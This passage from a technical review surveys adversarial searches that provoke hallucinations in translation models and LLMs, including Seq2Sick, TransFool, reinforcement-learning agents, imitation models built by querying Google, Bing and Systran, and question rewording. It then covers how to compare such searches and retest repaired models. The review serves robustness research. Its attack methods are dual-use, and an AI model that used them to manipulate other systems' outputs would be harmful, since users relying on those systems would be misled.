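| Delete a character | 5.63 | 5.73 |
| Swap two characters | 4.94 | 4.74 |

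Using the gradient to choose the changes made little difference, because damaging every word ruins the translation anyway. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that this kind of test is a poor way to compare attacks on such a fragile system.

Gradients helped far more when the aim was to remove one chosen word from the translation. For German, successful attacks using gradients changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits, and the search used about 1,900 queries instead of 7,800. But the running times were similar, because computing and sorting gradients takes time.

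They also tried to replace the chosen word with another. In one case, a misspelling of "Psychotherapeut" made the model call a man a psychopath. Replacing a word with the model's second choice was difficult, and replacing it with its hundredth choice succeeded less than a tenth as often.

These attacks on single words don't suit a hallucination search, because their success measure requires the rest of the translation to stay much the same. A detached translation would count as a failure. The gradient method is still useful if the searcher replaces the score.

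### Seq2Sick and completely different outputs

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, set a goal closer to detachment. Their "non-overlapping" attack looks for an input whose translation has a different word from the original translation at every position. It minimises this loss:

L = Σ max(−ε, score of original word at t − highest score of any other word at t)

The sum runs over the positions t in the original translation, and the scores are the numbers that the decoder turns into probabilities. Suppose ε is 1. If the original word scores 5 and its closest rival scores 3, that position adds 2 to the loss. If an edit changes the scores to 2 and 4, the difference is −2, but the position adds −1 because no position can add less than −ε. Widening the rival's lead doesn't lower the loss, so the optimiser can only reduce it at positions that haven't reached this limit.

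A second term limits the number of changed words:

penalty = λ × (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|)

Here δᵢ is the movement of word i's vector, and |δᵢ| is its length. The more usual penalty squares these lengths, which favours moving every word a little. With squares, the penalty is 2 for moving two words by 1 each and 4 for moving one word by 2. Seq2Sick's penalty is 2 in both cases. Each round of the search also shortens every movement by a fixed amount, and sets any movement shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.5, a movement of 2 becomes 1.5, and one of 0.3 becomes 0.

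The resulting vectors may not correspond to any real word, so after each step the program moves them to the nearest word in the vocabulary. A third term keeps the search close to real words. When Cheng and colleagues optimised without these precautions and looked for the nearest words only at the end, all 100 attempts to force a chosen word into a text summary failed.

The attack succeeded on 89.4 per cent of 500 English sentences when tested on an English–German model built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. It changed 3.5 words on average, nearly a third of the average sentence length of 11.5 words.

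The success rule also compares words position by position, so an attack can succeed even if the new translation contains all the old words. For example, adding "Heute" ("today") to the start of "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("A child in the water") would move every word by one place and count as a success. One of the paper's printed successes has this fault. The attack replaced "child" with "children" and "splashing" with "unionists". The new German output was clumsy, but it was still about children and water, and "Wasser" appeared in both translations. The 89.4 per cent success rate is therefore not a hallucination rate. Ignoring word positions when counting shared words would remove this fault.

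A second Seq2Sick attack forces chosen words into the translation. It succeeded on every sentence when given one keyword, on 91 per cent with two and on 69.6 per cent with three. In one example, the program added "dog" to the English to get the German for "dog sits" into the translation, so a correct translation would also have contained "Hund". Wallace and colleagues prevented this in their word-changing attack by banning the target word and its synonyms from the input.

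### TransFool and edits that read naturally

Seq2Sick often produces strange English because words that are close together in a translation model's vectors need not be similar in meaning. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, use vectors from a language model instead. Their program minimises:

log-probability of the correct translation + 20 × dissimilarity + 1.8 × unnaturalness

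All three terms are averages per token. Unnaturalness is the average negative log-probability that a language model gives to the edited sentence. Dissimilarity is the average of 1 minus the cosine between each original token and its replacement. If the program changes one token in 20 and the cosine is 0.6, the dissimilarity is 0.4/20 = 0.02, which adds 0.4 to the total. An unchanged token adds nothing, so this term discourages both large changes and many changes.

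In each round, TransFool moves all the token vectors a little in the direction that lowers the total, then finds the nearest real token for each. This is usually the original token, so only a few tokens change. The search stops when the BLEU score falls to 40 per cent of its original value, or after 500 rounds.

The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, for translation from English with two kinds of Transformer: Marian, a family of models for single language pairs, and mBART50, a multilingual model. An attack succeeds if it cuts BLEU by more than half. The second method in the table replaces words with those whose vectors are nearest in the translation model.

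| Model and target language | TransFool | Nearest neighbours | Seq2Sick | Tokens changed by TransFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | 69.4 | 36.5 | 27.0 | 13.9 |
| Marian, German | 69.5 | 39.2 | 35.6 | 13.6 |
| Marian, Chinese | 73.8 | 31.1 | 28.8 | 11.8 |
| mBART50, French | 60.7 | 30.8 | 25.5 | 10.6 |
| mBART50, German | 62.9 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 11.1 |
| mBART50, Chinese | 57.5 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 7.8 |

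Seq2Sick did far worse here than in its own tests, but Sadrizadeh and colleagues used different models, adapted the method and defined success differently. Its original result of 89.4 per cent is therefore no reason to prefer it.

Many of TransFool's successes must be ordinary translation errors rather than hallucinations. A fall in BLEU from 40 to 19 counts as a success, although a translation that scores 19 is usually still about the right subject. The attacks lowered BLEU by 53 to 74 per cent on average, but the character-based chrF by only 22 to 31 per cent. If all the successful attacks had produced unrelated text, chrF should have fallen much further.

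In one example, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec" in a sentence about Oregon enlisting 5,000 drivers for the country's biggest experiment. The French translation then left out that Quebec was the most eager participant and that it was enlisting the drivers, but kept Quebec, the experiment and the number. These omissions are real errors, and surprising after such a small change, but the translation is not detached from the source.

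### Making the output too long

NMTSloth, a 2022 testing tool, searches for small input edits that waste computing time by making translations excessively long. It uses gradients to find edits that lower the probability of the end-of-sentence token.

Suppose that after a complete translation the end token has a probability of 0.6 and a comma has 0.3. If an edit reverses these probabilities, a greedy decoder writes a comma and continues, although nothing in the source is left to translate. The extra text could easily turn into a loop, so searching for edits that make the end token less likely is a promising way to look for oscillatory hallucinations. But a long output may also be an accurate translation, and the method will miss detached sentences of normal length. A searcher can count repeated sequences in the longest outputs and check the rest with a similarity score.

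### Searching without gradients

A black-box searcher can still improve a candidate step by step. A greedy search tries many single changes, keeps the best one and then looks for a second. With 50 possible replacements for each of 20 tokens, two rounds take about 2,000 translations, whereas testing every pair of replacements would take 475,000. The greedy search will miss two changes that work only in combination. Keeping several partly edited sentences at each step, as in beam search, reduces this risk but takes more queries.

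An evolutionary search keeps a larger group of edited sentences. In each round it discards those with the worst scores, then combines and alters the rest to make new ones. With 20 sentences and ten rounds, it takes about 200 translations. Zou and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this kind on other tasks. Any such method relies on scores that improve gradually, but they may not do so as the edits get closer to causing a severe error.

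Zou and colleagues themselves used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent goes through the source from left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with one of up to 12 tokens that have similar vectors. Two things determine its reward:

- **Meaning:** a second program judges whether the edited source still matches the reference translation. The agent earns a small reward for each step at which it does. Training stops early, with a penalty, if every sentence in the batch fails this check.
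- **Damage:** at the end, the agent earns a larger reward for the relative fall in BLEU. A fall from 40 to 10 gives (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75, before weighting.

Training took about 30 hours on one graphics card. After that, the agent could edit new sentences quickly and without reference translations. The table shows its effect on BLEU. The last column gives human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how well the edited source kept the meaning of the original.

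| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English Transformer | 44.1 | 35.5 | 3.79 |
| Chinese–English recurrent | 40.9 | 31.6 | 3.81 |
| English–German Transformer | 29.1 | 19.3 | 3.79 |
| English–German recurrent | 25.4 | 21.3 | 3.95 |
| English–French Transformer | 34.7 | 21.3 | 3.78 |
| English–French recurrent | 32.6 | 22.3 | 3.87 |

These large drops in quality don't show that the agent found hallucinations. In one example, replacing a Chinese suffix with another of the same meaning changed the translation from "the persons involved in the case" to "the victim". That reverses who did what, but the rest of the sentence is correct. The output in the paper that came closest to being detached from its source was caused by a typing error, not the agent. With one character missing, a headline about a suicide bombing in Jerusalem was translated as "eastern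 jerusalem explores a case of eastern europe".

An agent rewarded only for outputs below the failure limit would receive almost no reward early in training, so it would have little to learn from. Rewarding every fall in BLEU avoids this problem but teaches the agent to cause ordinary errors. A searcher could compromise by rewarding every fall at first, then gradually increasing the fall required.

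The method needs no gradients from the translation model, but it isn't fully black-box, because it uses the model's token vectors to choose replacements. Agents trained against one kind of model also worked against the other. In Chinese–English, the agent trained against the recurrent model lowered the Transformer's score by 10.9 points, compared with 8.6 points for the agent trained against the Transformer itself.

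### Attacking a copy of the model

This kind of transfer gives black-box searchers an indirect way to use gradients. Wallace and colleagues tested it on the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran in 2020:

1. Send the service a large collection of English sentences and save its translations.
2. Train a new model, the imitation model, on these pairs.
3. Use gradients to find inputs that make the imitation model fail.
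4. Try those inputs on the service.

Trained on about 4.5 million sentences, the imitation models came within 0.6 BLEU of the services on news text. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the data could cost as little as $10. The search therefore costs little but requires many queries, so copying a service is only worthwhile for someone who plans to test many inputs.

One experiment tested whether replacing source tokens could change a word in the translation to its opposite. This worked on 77 to 88 per cent of sentences for the imitation models, with 10 to 13 per cent of the tokens changed. Between 12 and 23 per cent of the successful inputs also worked on the real services. Inputs found with a model trained on public data, instead of on the service's translations, worked on Google only 8.8 per cent of the time.

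In another experiment, which came closer to a search for hallucinations, Wallace and colleagues looked for a single phrase that would ruin the translation of any sentence it followed. They started with seven random tokens and repeatedly replaced them to make the original translations less probable, averaging the gradients over many sentences. They ended up with one German word repeated seven times.

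They added this phrase to 200 English sentences and compared Systran's new translations with its original ones, which gave a BLEU score of only 5.5. Their version of BLEU still gives 100 to an output that contains the original translation plus some extra words, so translating the added phrase cannot by itself explain the low score. Two sets of seven random tokens gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8, so the damage depended on which tokens were added and not only on how many.

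Wallace and colleagues describe the new translations as almost entirely unrelated to the originals. One printed output repeats the added word over and over, which looks like an oscillatory hallucination. Another translates a comment on machine translation as a German sentence about manuscripts, which looks like a detached one. However, nobody sorted the 200 outputs by type, and the added phrase comes from the target language, so some loops may partly copy the input. The method also needs seven insertions, far more than the single token in earlier searches.

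They tested this phrase on only one service, and all the services have changed since 2020. A related phrase made Bing leave out both the phrase and any text after it in 76 of 100 cases. This is a serious failure, but it is an omission, not a hallucination.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues skipped the copying step and used Marian's gradients to choose edits. They queried mBART50 only to check whether an edit had worked. The table compares their method with WSLS, a black-box search that replaces words.

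| Target language | TransFool success | TransFool queries | WSLS success | WSLS queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 70.2% | 27 | 56.2% | 1,423 |
| German | 66.8% | 23 | 44.3% | 1,262 |
| Chinese | 63.3% | 36 | 40.0% | 1,782 |

Using gradients from an openly available model can therefore reduce the number of queries by more than 97 per cent. This approach worked even when the two models translated into different languages. Edits chosen with an English–German model succeeded on 61.7 per cent of sentences when mBART50 translated them into French.

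Hallucinations may transfer less easily than ordinary errors, since the English sentences that caused them when translated into Chinese rarely did so in other languages. That result came from unaltered sentences and a different model, so it doesn't contradict the high transfer rate for ordinary errors, but that rate is weak evidence that hallucinations will transfer too.

### Adapting these attacks to hallucinations

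Of the attacks above, only Seq2Sick's non-overlapping attack and the universal phrase aim for an output that has little in common with the original translation, and neither requires the output to be unrelated to the source. TransFool, the reinforcement-learning agent and the first experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues aim only to lower translation quality. The others aim at a chosen word, missing text or extra length.

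Someone looking for hallucinations could combine their search methods with the tests described earlier:

1. Choose seeds that the model translates well.
2. Use gradients, from the model itself or a similar one, to list the insertions or swaps that most reduce the probability of the first few tokens of the translation.
3. Translate the edited sentences at the top of the list.
4. Apply the two-threshold test, then use LaBSE to compare each flagged output with the edited source.
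5. Read the outputs that fail both checks.

None of these studies reports how many detached translations such a search would find. The design is sensible, but its advantage over random insertion is unproven.

### Rewriting questions for language models

Newer attacks on large language models often rewrite whole sentences instead of replacing tokens. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) gives a model a passage and a question about it, then keeps the passage fixed and looks for a rewording of the question that makes the answer unfaithful to the passage. Another language model checks that the original and reworded questions each follow from the other.

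One method they adapt is SECA, which other researchers introduced in 2025 for multiple-choice questions. A language model proposes rewordings, and a checker removes those that change the meaning or read badly. The search keeps the candidate that scores highest for unfaithfulness and repeats the process. The black-box version needs only the tested model's answers, which a separate language model scores.

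The next table gives the percentage of previously correct answers that became unfaithful with this version. Each set had 100 questions. The last set uses deliberately false passages, so a model fails if it answers from general knowledge rather than from the passage.

| Model | Financial documents | Mixed topics | False passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0 | 14.0 | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.0 | 22.0 | 52.3 |
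| GPT-5 mini | 25.0 | 24.0 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3 | 10.0 | 56.8 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1 | 40.0 | 57.1 |

Token-level methods did much worse in tests on small open models. A gradient-based attack succeeded at most 27 per cent of the time, and often far less, and it tended to produce unnatural questions. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small models without extended reasoning, and say it is unclear whether larger reasoning models fail the same way.

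In the black-box SECA attacks, only 10.7 per cent of failures contained unsupported content, while 28.7 per cent involved faulty reasoning and 22.7 per cent were refusals or claims that the passage lacked the answer. Some of the attacks on open models deliberately steered the model towards the reply "Unable to answer".

The biggest obstacle to using this method for translation is that a reworded sentence needs a new translation, whereas a reworded question keeps the same correct answer. Suppose a program changes "The train is late today" to "Today's train has been delayed". A good German translation of the second sentence may share few words with a translation of the first, so the two-threshold test could wrongly flag it as a hallucination. To avoid this, someone using the method would need to compare the output with the reworded source or get a new reference translation.

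The high success rates on false passages also have no close equivalent in translation. False passages conflict with the model's general knowledge, but most sentences that people translate don't contradict anything the model has learned. And because a rewrite changes many words at once, it can't isolate the word that caused a failure the way a single insertion can.

The check for equal meaning is easier to reuse. A searcher could apply it to the seed and the edited sentence before querying the translation model, which would have removed the frisbee example. The check would work better for rewrites and word swaps than for misspellings or inserted tokens, because the judge may reject a damaged sentence that a human reader would still understand.

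## Measuring and comparing search procedures

Papers on provoked hallucinations usually report success as a percentage, but they don't all divide by the same number. One set of results can give three different rates:

- the share of seeds that fail at least once
- the share of attempts that succeed, where an attempt is one edited sentence
- the number of hits per thousand queries, where a hit is an edited sentence that causes a hallucination and the queries include translations of unaltered seeds

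The share of seeds depends heavily on how many edits the searcher tries. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that a seed fails at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here is the result when one attempt in 1,000 succeeds:

| Attempts per seed | Seeds that fail at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 3.0% |
| 1,600 | 79.8% |

Two searchers could therefore report 80 per cent and 0.3 per cent for the same model, using edits that work equally well.

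Real attempts are not independent, because some sentences are much more fragile than others. Raunak and colleagues counted both failed seeds and failed insertions, which is enough to calculate all three rates for their experiment with 30 words and 100 seeds per group. The table uses their chrF-based memorization values and assumes that every seed passed the seed limit.

| Measure | Memorised seeds | Random seeds |
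|---|---|---|
| Seeds that failed at least once | 51% | 1% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 14.4% | 0.03% |
| Hits per thousand queries | 139 | 0.3 |

Memorised sentences look 51 times as fragile by the first measure and 431 times as fragile by the second. If each insertion had had an independent 14.4 per cent chance of causing a failure, about 99 of the 100 memorised seeds would have failed. Only 51 did, so the failures were concentrated in about half the sentences.

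This concentration also means that returns diminish. If those 51 seeds were equally fragile, trying five words on each of the 100 seeds would have broken about 41 of them with 600 queries, while the full search used 3,100 queries to break all 51. The shorter search finds about 68 fragile seeds per thousand queries and the full search about 16, so a rate per query means little without the query budget.

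### Why 73 per cent and 0.3 per cent are not comparable

Insertions made models hallucinate on 73 per cent of sentences in the 2018 experiments, while the average hallucination rates that Guerreiro and colleagues reported in 2023 were all below 0.3 per cent. The two searches differed in almost every respect, so these figures don't show that models had become hundreds of times more robust.

| | 2018 search | 2023 search |
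|---|---|---|
| What the percentage counts | seeds that failed at least once | edited sentences that failed, judging by the published figures |
| Attempts per seed | about 1,280 | 3 |
| Edits | one inserted token | insertion, misspelling or capitals |
| Model | small recurrent network | large multilingual Transformers and ChatGPT |
| Decoding | greedy | beam of four, or sampling for ChatGPT |
| Seed and failure limits | 0.09 and 0.01, adjusted BLEU | 9 and 3, spBLEU × 100 |
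| Seeds kept | all above the limit | best fifth of those above the limit for every model |

The older figure does not determine the success rate per attempt. If each broken seed failed on only one of its 1,280 insertions, the rate would be 0.06 per cent. If each failed on all of them, it would be 73 per cent. The true rate is probably well above the minimum, since failures tend to cluster, but the published percentage does not rule out a rate below 0.3 per cent. Newer models may well be more robust than older ones, but showing this would require running the same search on both.

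### How to run a fair comparison

A comparison of two search procedures needs the following steps:

1. Choose the seeds in advance and give every procedure the same ones.
2. Give every procedure the same query budget, including the translations used to screen seeds.
3. Run random edits of the same type and size as a baseline.
4. Keep the decoding settings the same.
5. Ask people who know both languages to read a random sample of the flagged outputs, without knowing which procedure produced them. Add some unflagged outputs to estimate how many hallucinations the automatic test misses.
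6. Report the raw counts, with an interval for each rate.

Screening sentences for seeds can use much of the query budget. Shi and colleagues translated 2,000 sentences to find 351 seeds for one of their models, then translated 14,722 edited versions. Screening took 12 per cent of their queries, but would have taken 85 per cent if they had tried only one edit per seed. Researchers who use gradients should also report running time, because a query count doesn't include the work of computing gradients.

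The random baseline shows how much of a procedure's success comes from how it chooses edits. A similar control can isolate the effect of a particular token. For example, Tang and colleagues compared inserting an unknown token with inserting a common word at the same positions in the same sentences. For typing errors, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) provides a ready-made baseline with fixed error levels on a public set of sentences.

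Decoding also needs to be the same, since switching from greedy decoding to beam search had a large effect in the 2018 experiments.

Testing both procedures on the same seeds makes a small difference easier to detect. Suppose procedure A breaks 30 of 1,000 seeds and procedure B breaks 18, with 12 seeds broken by both. Those 12 don't help show which procedure is better, so the comparison depends on the 18 seeds that only A broke and the 6 that only B broke. If the procedures were equally good, each of these 24 seeds would be as likely to be broken by A as by B, like 24 coin tosses. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so A is probably better.

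### Small counts and zero hits

Most searches on good models find only a few hallucinations, so the measured rates are very uncertain. In Raunak and colleagues' main comparison, the share of fragile seeds is clearly higher for memorised sentences (95 per cent interval 41 to 61 per cent) than for random ones (almost 0 to 5 per cent). For the exact-match comparison, with 8 failures against 4, the intervals overlap (4 to 15 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent).

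Finding no hallucinations does not mean that the rate is zero. The chance of no hits in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

p ≈ 3/n

In a 2023 test, the M2M-100 models had no failures in five high-resource languages. Each model was tested on about 6,030 edited sentences, so its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/6,030, or about one in 2,000. SMaLL100 had one failure in the same test, which is too small a difference to show that it was less robust.

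The formula gives too low a limit if attempts on the same seed tend to fail together. Using the number of seeds as n is safer in that case. Shi and colleagues found no unrelated translations after 30,079 character deletions with their larger English–Chinese model, which suggests a limit of 0.01 per cent of deletions. But those deletions came from 506 sentences, so up to 0.6 per cent of similar sentences could be vulnerable to at least one deletion.

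When there are enough hits, a searcher can calculate an interval for the hit rate by resampling seeds. Each resample draws as many seeds as the original set contains, at random and with repeats allowed, and keeps all the attempts on each seed together. The searcher calculates the hit rate in each of a few thousand resamples, and the middle 95 per cent of those rates gives the interval. Resampling individual attempts would treat 30 edits of one fragile sentence as 30 independent pieces of evidence.

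### Correcting for false alarms

A large count can be misleading if most flagged outputs are ordinary errors. Shi and colleagues read every output that scored below their failure limit. The table shows what they found for character deletion in English-to-Chinese translation. Before training the model in the middle row, they removed sentence pairs with English letters on the Chinese side.

| Training pairs | Flagged outputs | Severe errors | Unrelated to the source |
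|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 96 | 18 | 3 |
| 831,941 | 63 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 million | 119 | 33 | 0 |

For the first model, only 19 per cent of flagged outputs were severe errors and 3 per cent were unrelated to the source. The model trained on ten million pairs had more flagged outputs and more severe errors than any other model, but no unrelated translations. Someone who counted only flagged outputs would have wrongly picked this model as the best place to find detached hallucinations.

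The share of real errors also varied between models, from 8 to 28 per cent for severe errors. A searcher therefore can't measure precision once and apply that figure to every model or procedure.

If there are too many outputs to read, reading a random sample gives an estimate of how many are hallucinations. Suppose a search flags 1,000 outputs, and 10 of a random sample of 50 are hallucinations. The best estimate is 200 hallucinations in total, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 110 to 330. Another procedure with an estimate of 250 would not be clearly better.

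### Checking that the edit was fair

A change in the translation is a fault only if the edit to the source did not warrant it. Michel, Li and colleagues argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) that a good adversarial edit preserves the meaning of the source but destroys the meaning of the translation. Changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" fails this test, because a correct translation should change too.

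They measure the two parts separately. Source similarity, s, compares the original and edited sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The damage to the translation, d, is its relative loss of similarity to the reference:

d = (score before − score after) ÷ score before

If the score does not fall, d is 0. They call an attack successful when:

s + d > 1

This means the attack destroyed more of the translation's meaning than of the source's. For instance, when d = 0.3, an edit with s = 0.9 succeeds but one with s = 0.6 does not.

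People can rate how similar two sentences are on a six-point scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences have essentially the same meaning and are both well formed, and a 4 allows some unnatural expressions. A 0 means the meanings are completely different or one sentence is meaningless.

Human judgements are expensive, so Michel and colleagues compared them with automatic scores on 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones. The character-based score chrF agreed best with the human ratings, but its correlations of 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English make it only a rough substitute for them. BLEU's correlations were 0.42 and 0.36.

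They then used gradients to choose three word replacements per sentence, under different restrictions. These are the results for a French–English Transformer that split words into pieces, with chrF as the score and every figure multiplied by 100:

| Allowed replacement | Source similarity | Damage to translation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word or piece | 72.7 | 25.3 | 97.9 |
| One of the ten nearest in the model's vectors | 76.5 | 18.6 | 95.2 |
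| The same word with letters swapped or repeated | 88.0 | 17.9 | 105.8 |

Unrestricted replacements damaged translations the most, but they also changed the source the most. Only the letter edits had average sums above 100 for every model and language pair tested. Part of their advantage comes from chrF, which counts the letters that a misspelling leaves in place. For Czech and German sources, the nearest-word replacements scored as more similar to the original under a different metric that matches related word forms.

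The success rule is too lenient for a hallucination search. Suppose a translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.005, as in a typical case that the two-threshold test would flag. Then d is 0.99, and the attack succeeds if the source similarity is above 0.01, even if the searcher has replaced nearly the whole sentence. A separate minimum for source similarity would be better, and Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both numbers anyway.

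A success by this measure is not necessarily a hallucination either. In one of their published successes, misspelling three words in a French sentence about lawsuits shrinks the model's output to "de plus.", the last two French words it should have translated before "procès". The sum is 1.65, but many researchers would not count the output as a hallucination because it is a fragment copied from the source.

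### Where the criteria fit insertions and deletions badly

Automatic similarity scores work poorly when a tiny edit changes the meaning. Inserting "not" into "the train is late today" reverses the statement but leaves nearly every letter sequence intact, so the score stays high. Conversely, harmless misspellings can sharply lower the score of a short sentence. Michel and colleagues changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969") to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". A French reader would understand it at once, but its source similarity measured by chrF was only 0.54.

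Human ratings also become ambiguous when the inserted token has no meaning. One rater might give a sentence with a stray "und" at the front a 4 because it is slightly unnatural, while another might give it a 0 because they consider it meaningless. The placeholder for an unknown word is even harder to rate, because it stands for text that the model cannot identify. Michel and colleagues gave their raters no extra instructions about typing errors, so anyone using the scale for insertions should write instructions for rating them.

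For word deletions, the comparison should be with the edited sentence, so a reader should ask whether the output represents the words that remain.

Asking the same question also makes it less important for edits to strictly preserve meaning when the search is for detached hallucinations rather than ordinary errors. If inserting "not" changes the translation from saying a train is late to saying it is on time, the model has translated the edited sentence correctly, but a translation about UN peacekeeping would be wrong under any reading of that sentence.

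### Counting different failures

Two procedures with the same number of hits can reveal very different amounts about a model. One might find 50 unrelated sentences that trigger hallucinations, while the other finds 50 variants of a single sentence. A useful report therefore gives the number of distinct seeds and distinct outputs, and counts detached and oscillatory hallucinations separately. Listing the inserted tokens that caused the most failures also helps, since one unusual symbol may account for many of them.

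Repeated outputs are common even on unaltered text. Guerreiro and colleagues found only 44 different translations among the 118 fully detached hallucinations in their 2022 dataset. If many inputs lead to the same output, they may share one cause in the training data, and fixing that problem could remove many hits at once.

### Testing other models

To measure transfer, a searcher runs the successful inputs on a second model and counts how many also cause hallucinations there. The second model must first translate the unaltered seeds acceptably, because otherwise the edits may not be the cause of its failures. The searcher also runs random edits of the same seeds on the second model to estimate how often it fails on edits that weren't chosen by the search.

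The choice of second model affects the result. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues looked for unaltered sentences that made one multilingual model hallucinate but that another could translate properly. Models from the M2M-100 family were less successful at correcting each other's detached hallucinations than their oscillatory ones, probably because they shared training data. NLLB, a model from a different family, translated the same sentences much better. High transfer within a family may therefore reflect a flaw in the shared training data rather than a general weakness of translation models.

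Some failures may disappear after even a small change to the same model. In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations that a detector had flagged and generated ten alternatives for each, randomly switching off parts of the network for each one. They then used a quality estimation program to choose the best alternative. The share of correct translations rose from 33 to 85 per cent, and the rate of hallucinations fell to a third of its original level. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct.

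### Retesting a repaired model

Because of this instability, rerunning only the old failures is a risky way to check a repair. Almost any retraining changes the weights, so some failures will probably disappear even if the model is no more robust. A developer can estimate this effect by retraining a second copy without the repair and testing it on the same inputs. They should also rerun the whole search on the repaired model, since it may have new weak points.

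The new search should include kinds of edit that were not used in the repair. Michel and colleagues trained French–English models on edited sentences, then attacked them by swapping letters. The attack lowered the original model's score by 23.6 per cent. After training on sentences with swapped letters, the loss was 15.7 per cent. After training on unrestricted word replacements it was 25.7 per cent, so that training gave no protection against swapped letters. They didn't report the reverse test, so the model trained on swapped letters may also have remained vulnerable to word replacements.

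The data augmentation that Agarwal and colleagues used in 2018 had a similar limit, so a developer who repairs a model by training it on inserted tokens should also test it with deletions and misspellings.

Repairing a model can also make it worse at translating unedited text. When Michel and colleagues trained the French–English model only on sentences with unrestricted replacements, its chrF score on unedited text fell from 55.7 to 53.4. Training only on sentences with swapped letters gave 55.6. They suggest that unrestricted edits often changed the meaning, so the model was learning from wrong translations. Checking that edits preserve meaning is therefore as important when repairing a model as when measuring an attack.

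### Do provoked hallucinations resemble natural ones?

In 2022, Guerreiro and colleagues objected to studying hallucinations in artificial settings. They also tested earlier findings on unaltered text, and two of those findings held up poorly.

On clean text, nearly all the translations in which the decoder put most of its attention on the end-of-sentence token were correct, although this pattern had been thought to mean that the decoder was probably hallucinating. Among detached hallucinations, only 4 of the 44 distinct outputs were exact copies of training sentences, whereas most hallucinations were exact copies in one of Raunak and colleagues' experiments with mismatched training pairs. Many of the 44 did contain long passages that were common in the training data, so the earlier finding was partly right.

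Results for unfamiliar domains don't always carry over to larger models either. Small models trained on a single domain hallucinated far more often outside it, but the 2023 study found no consistent increase when multilingual models translated medical text instead of Wikipedia. In low-resource languages, the smallest M2M-100 model hallucinated on 6.3 per cent of medical sentences and 7.8 per cent of Wikipedia sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest this is because the models had already seen many domains in their billions of training sentences.

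Xu and colleagues trained their detector only on hallucinations caused by edits, but it also recognised natural ones, which partly answers the objection.

Xu and colleagues' main test used unaltered sentences, but it still represents unusual conditions. To find enough hallucinations, they took the sentences from domains that the models had not been trained on, and mostly chose translations with low quality or similarity scores.

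Their small test on ordinary news text is more relevant to the objection. Nine of the 20 translations the detector rated most suspicious were hallucinations (95 per cent interval: 23 to 68 per cent). But a classifier that was trained on artificially corrupted translation pairs and had no access to the model's internals did equally well. The test therefore shows that the symptoms help find hallucinations in ordinary text, but not that they work better than other signs.

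Even when hallucinations share symptoms, a model that resists edits doesn't necessarily hallucinate less in normal use. The 2023 study measured how often four models hallucinated on edited inputs and in normal use. This table ranks the models on both rates, with 1 for the model that hallucinated most often.

| Model | Low-resource, unaltered | Low-resource, edited | Mid-resource, unaltered | Mid-resource, edited |
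|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| M2M-100 small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| M2M-100 medium | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| M2M-100 large | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The rankings nearly match for mid-resource languages, with a rank correlation of 0.8, but the correlation for low-resource languages is zero. Four models are too few to establish whether the rankings generally agree, and some of the rates for edited text are based on only a handful of failures. The two experiments also used partly different languages, and only the one with unaltered text included translation into English. Still, these results do not justify replacing measurements of natural hallucinations with a search on edited sentences.

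The objection therefore applies most strongly to using provoked failures to estimate how often users will see hallucinations, or to assuming that a detector tested on those failures will work on clean text. It applies much less to stress tests. Someone choosing between models for everyday use should measure hallucinations on a large sample of the text they need to translate, and report the results of any search separately.
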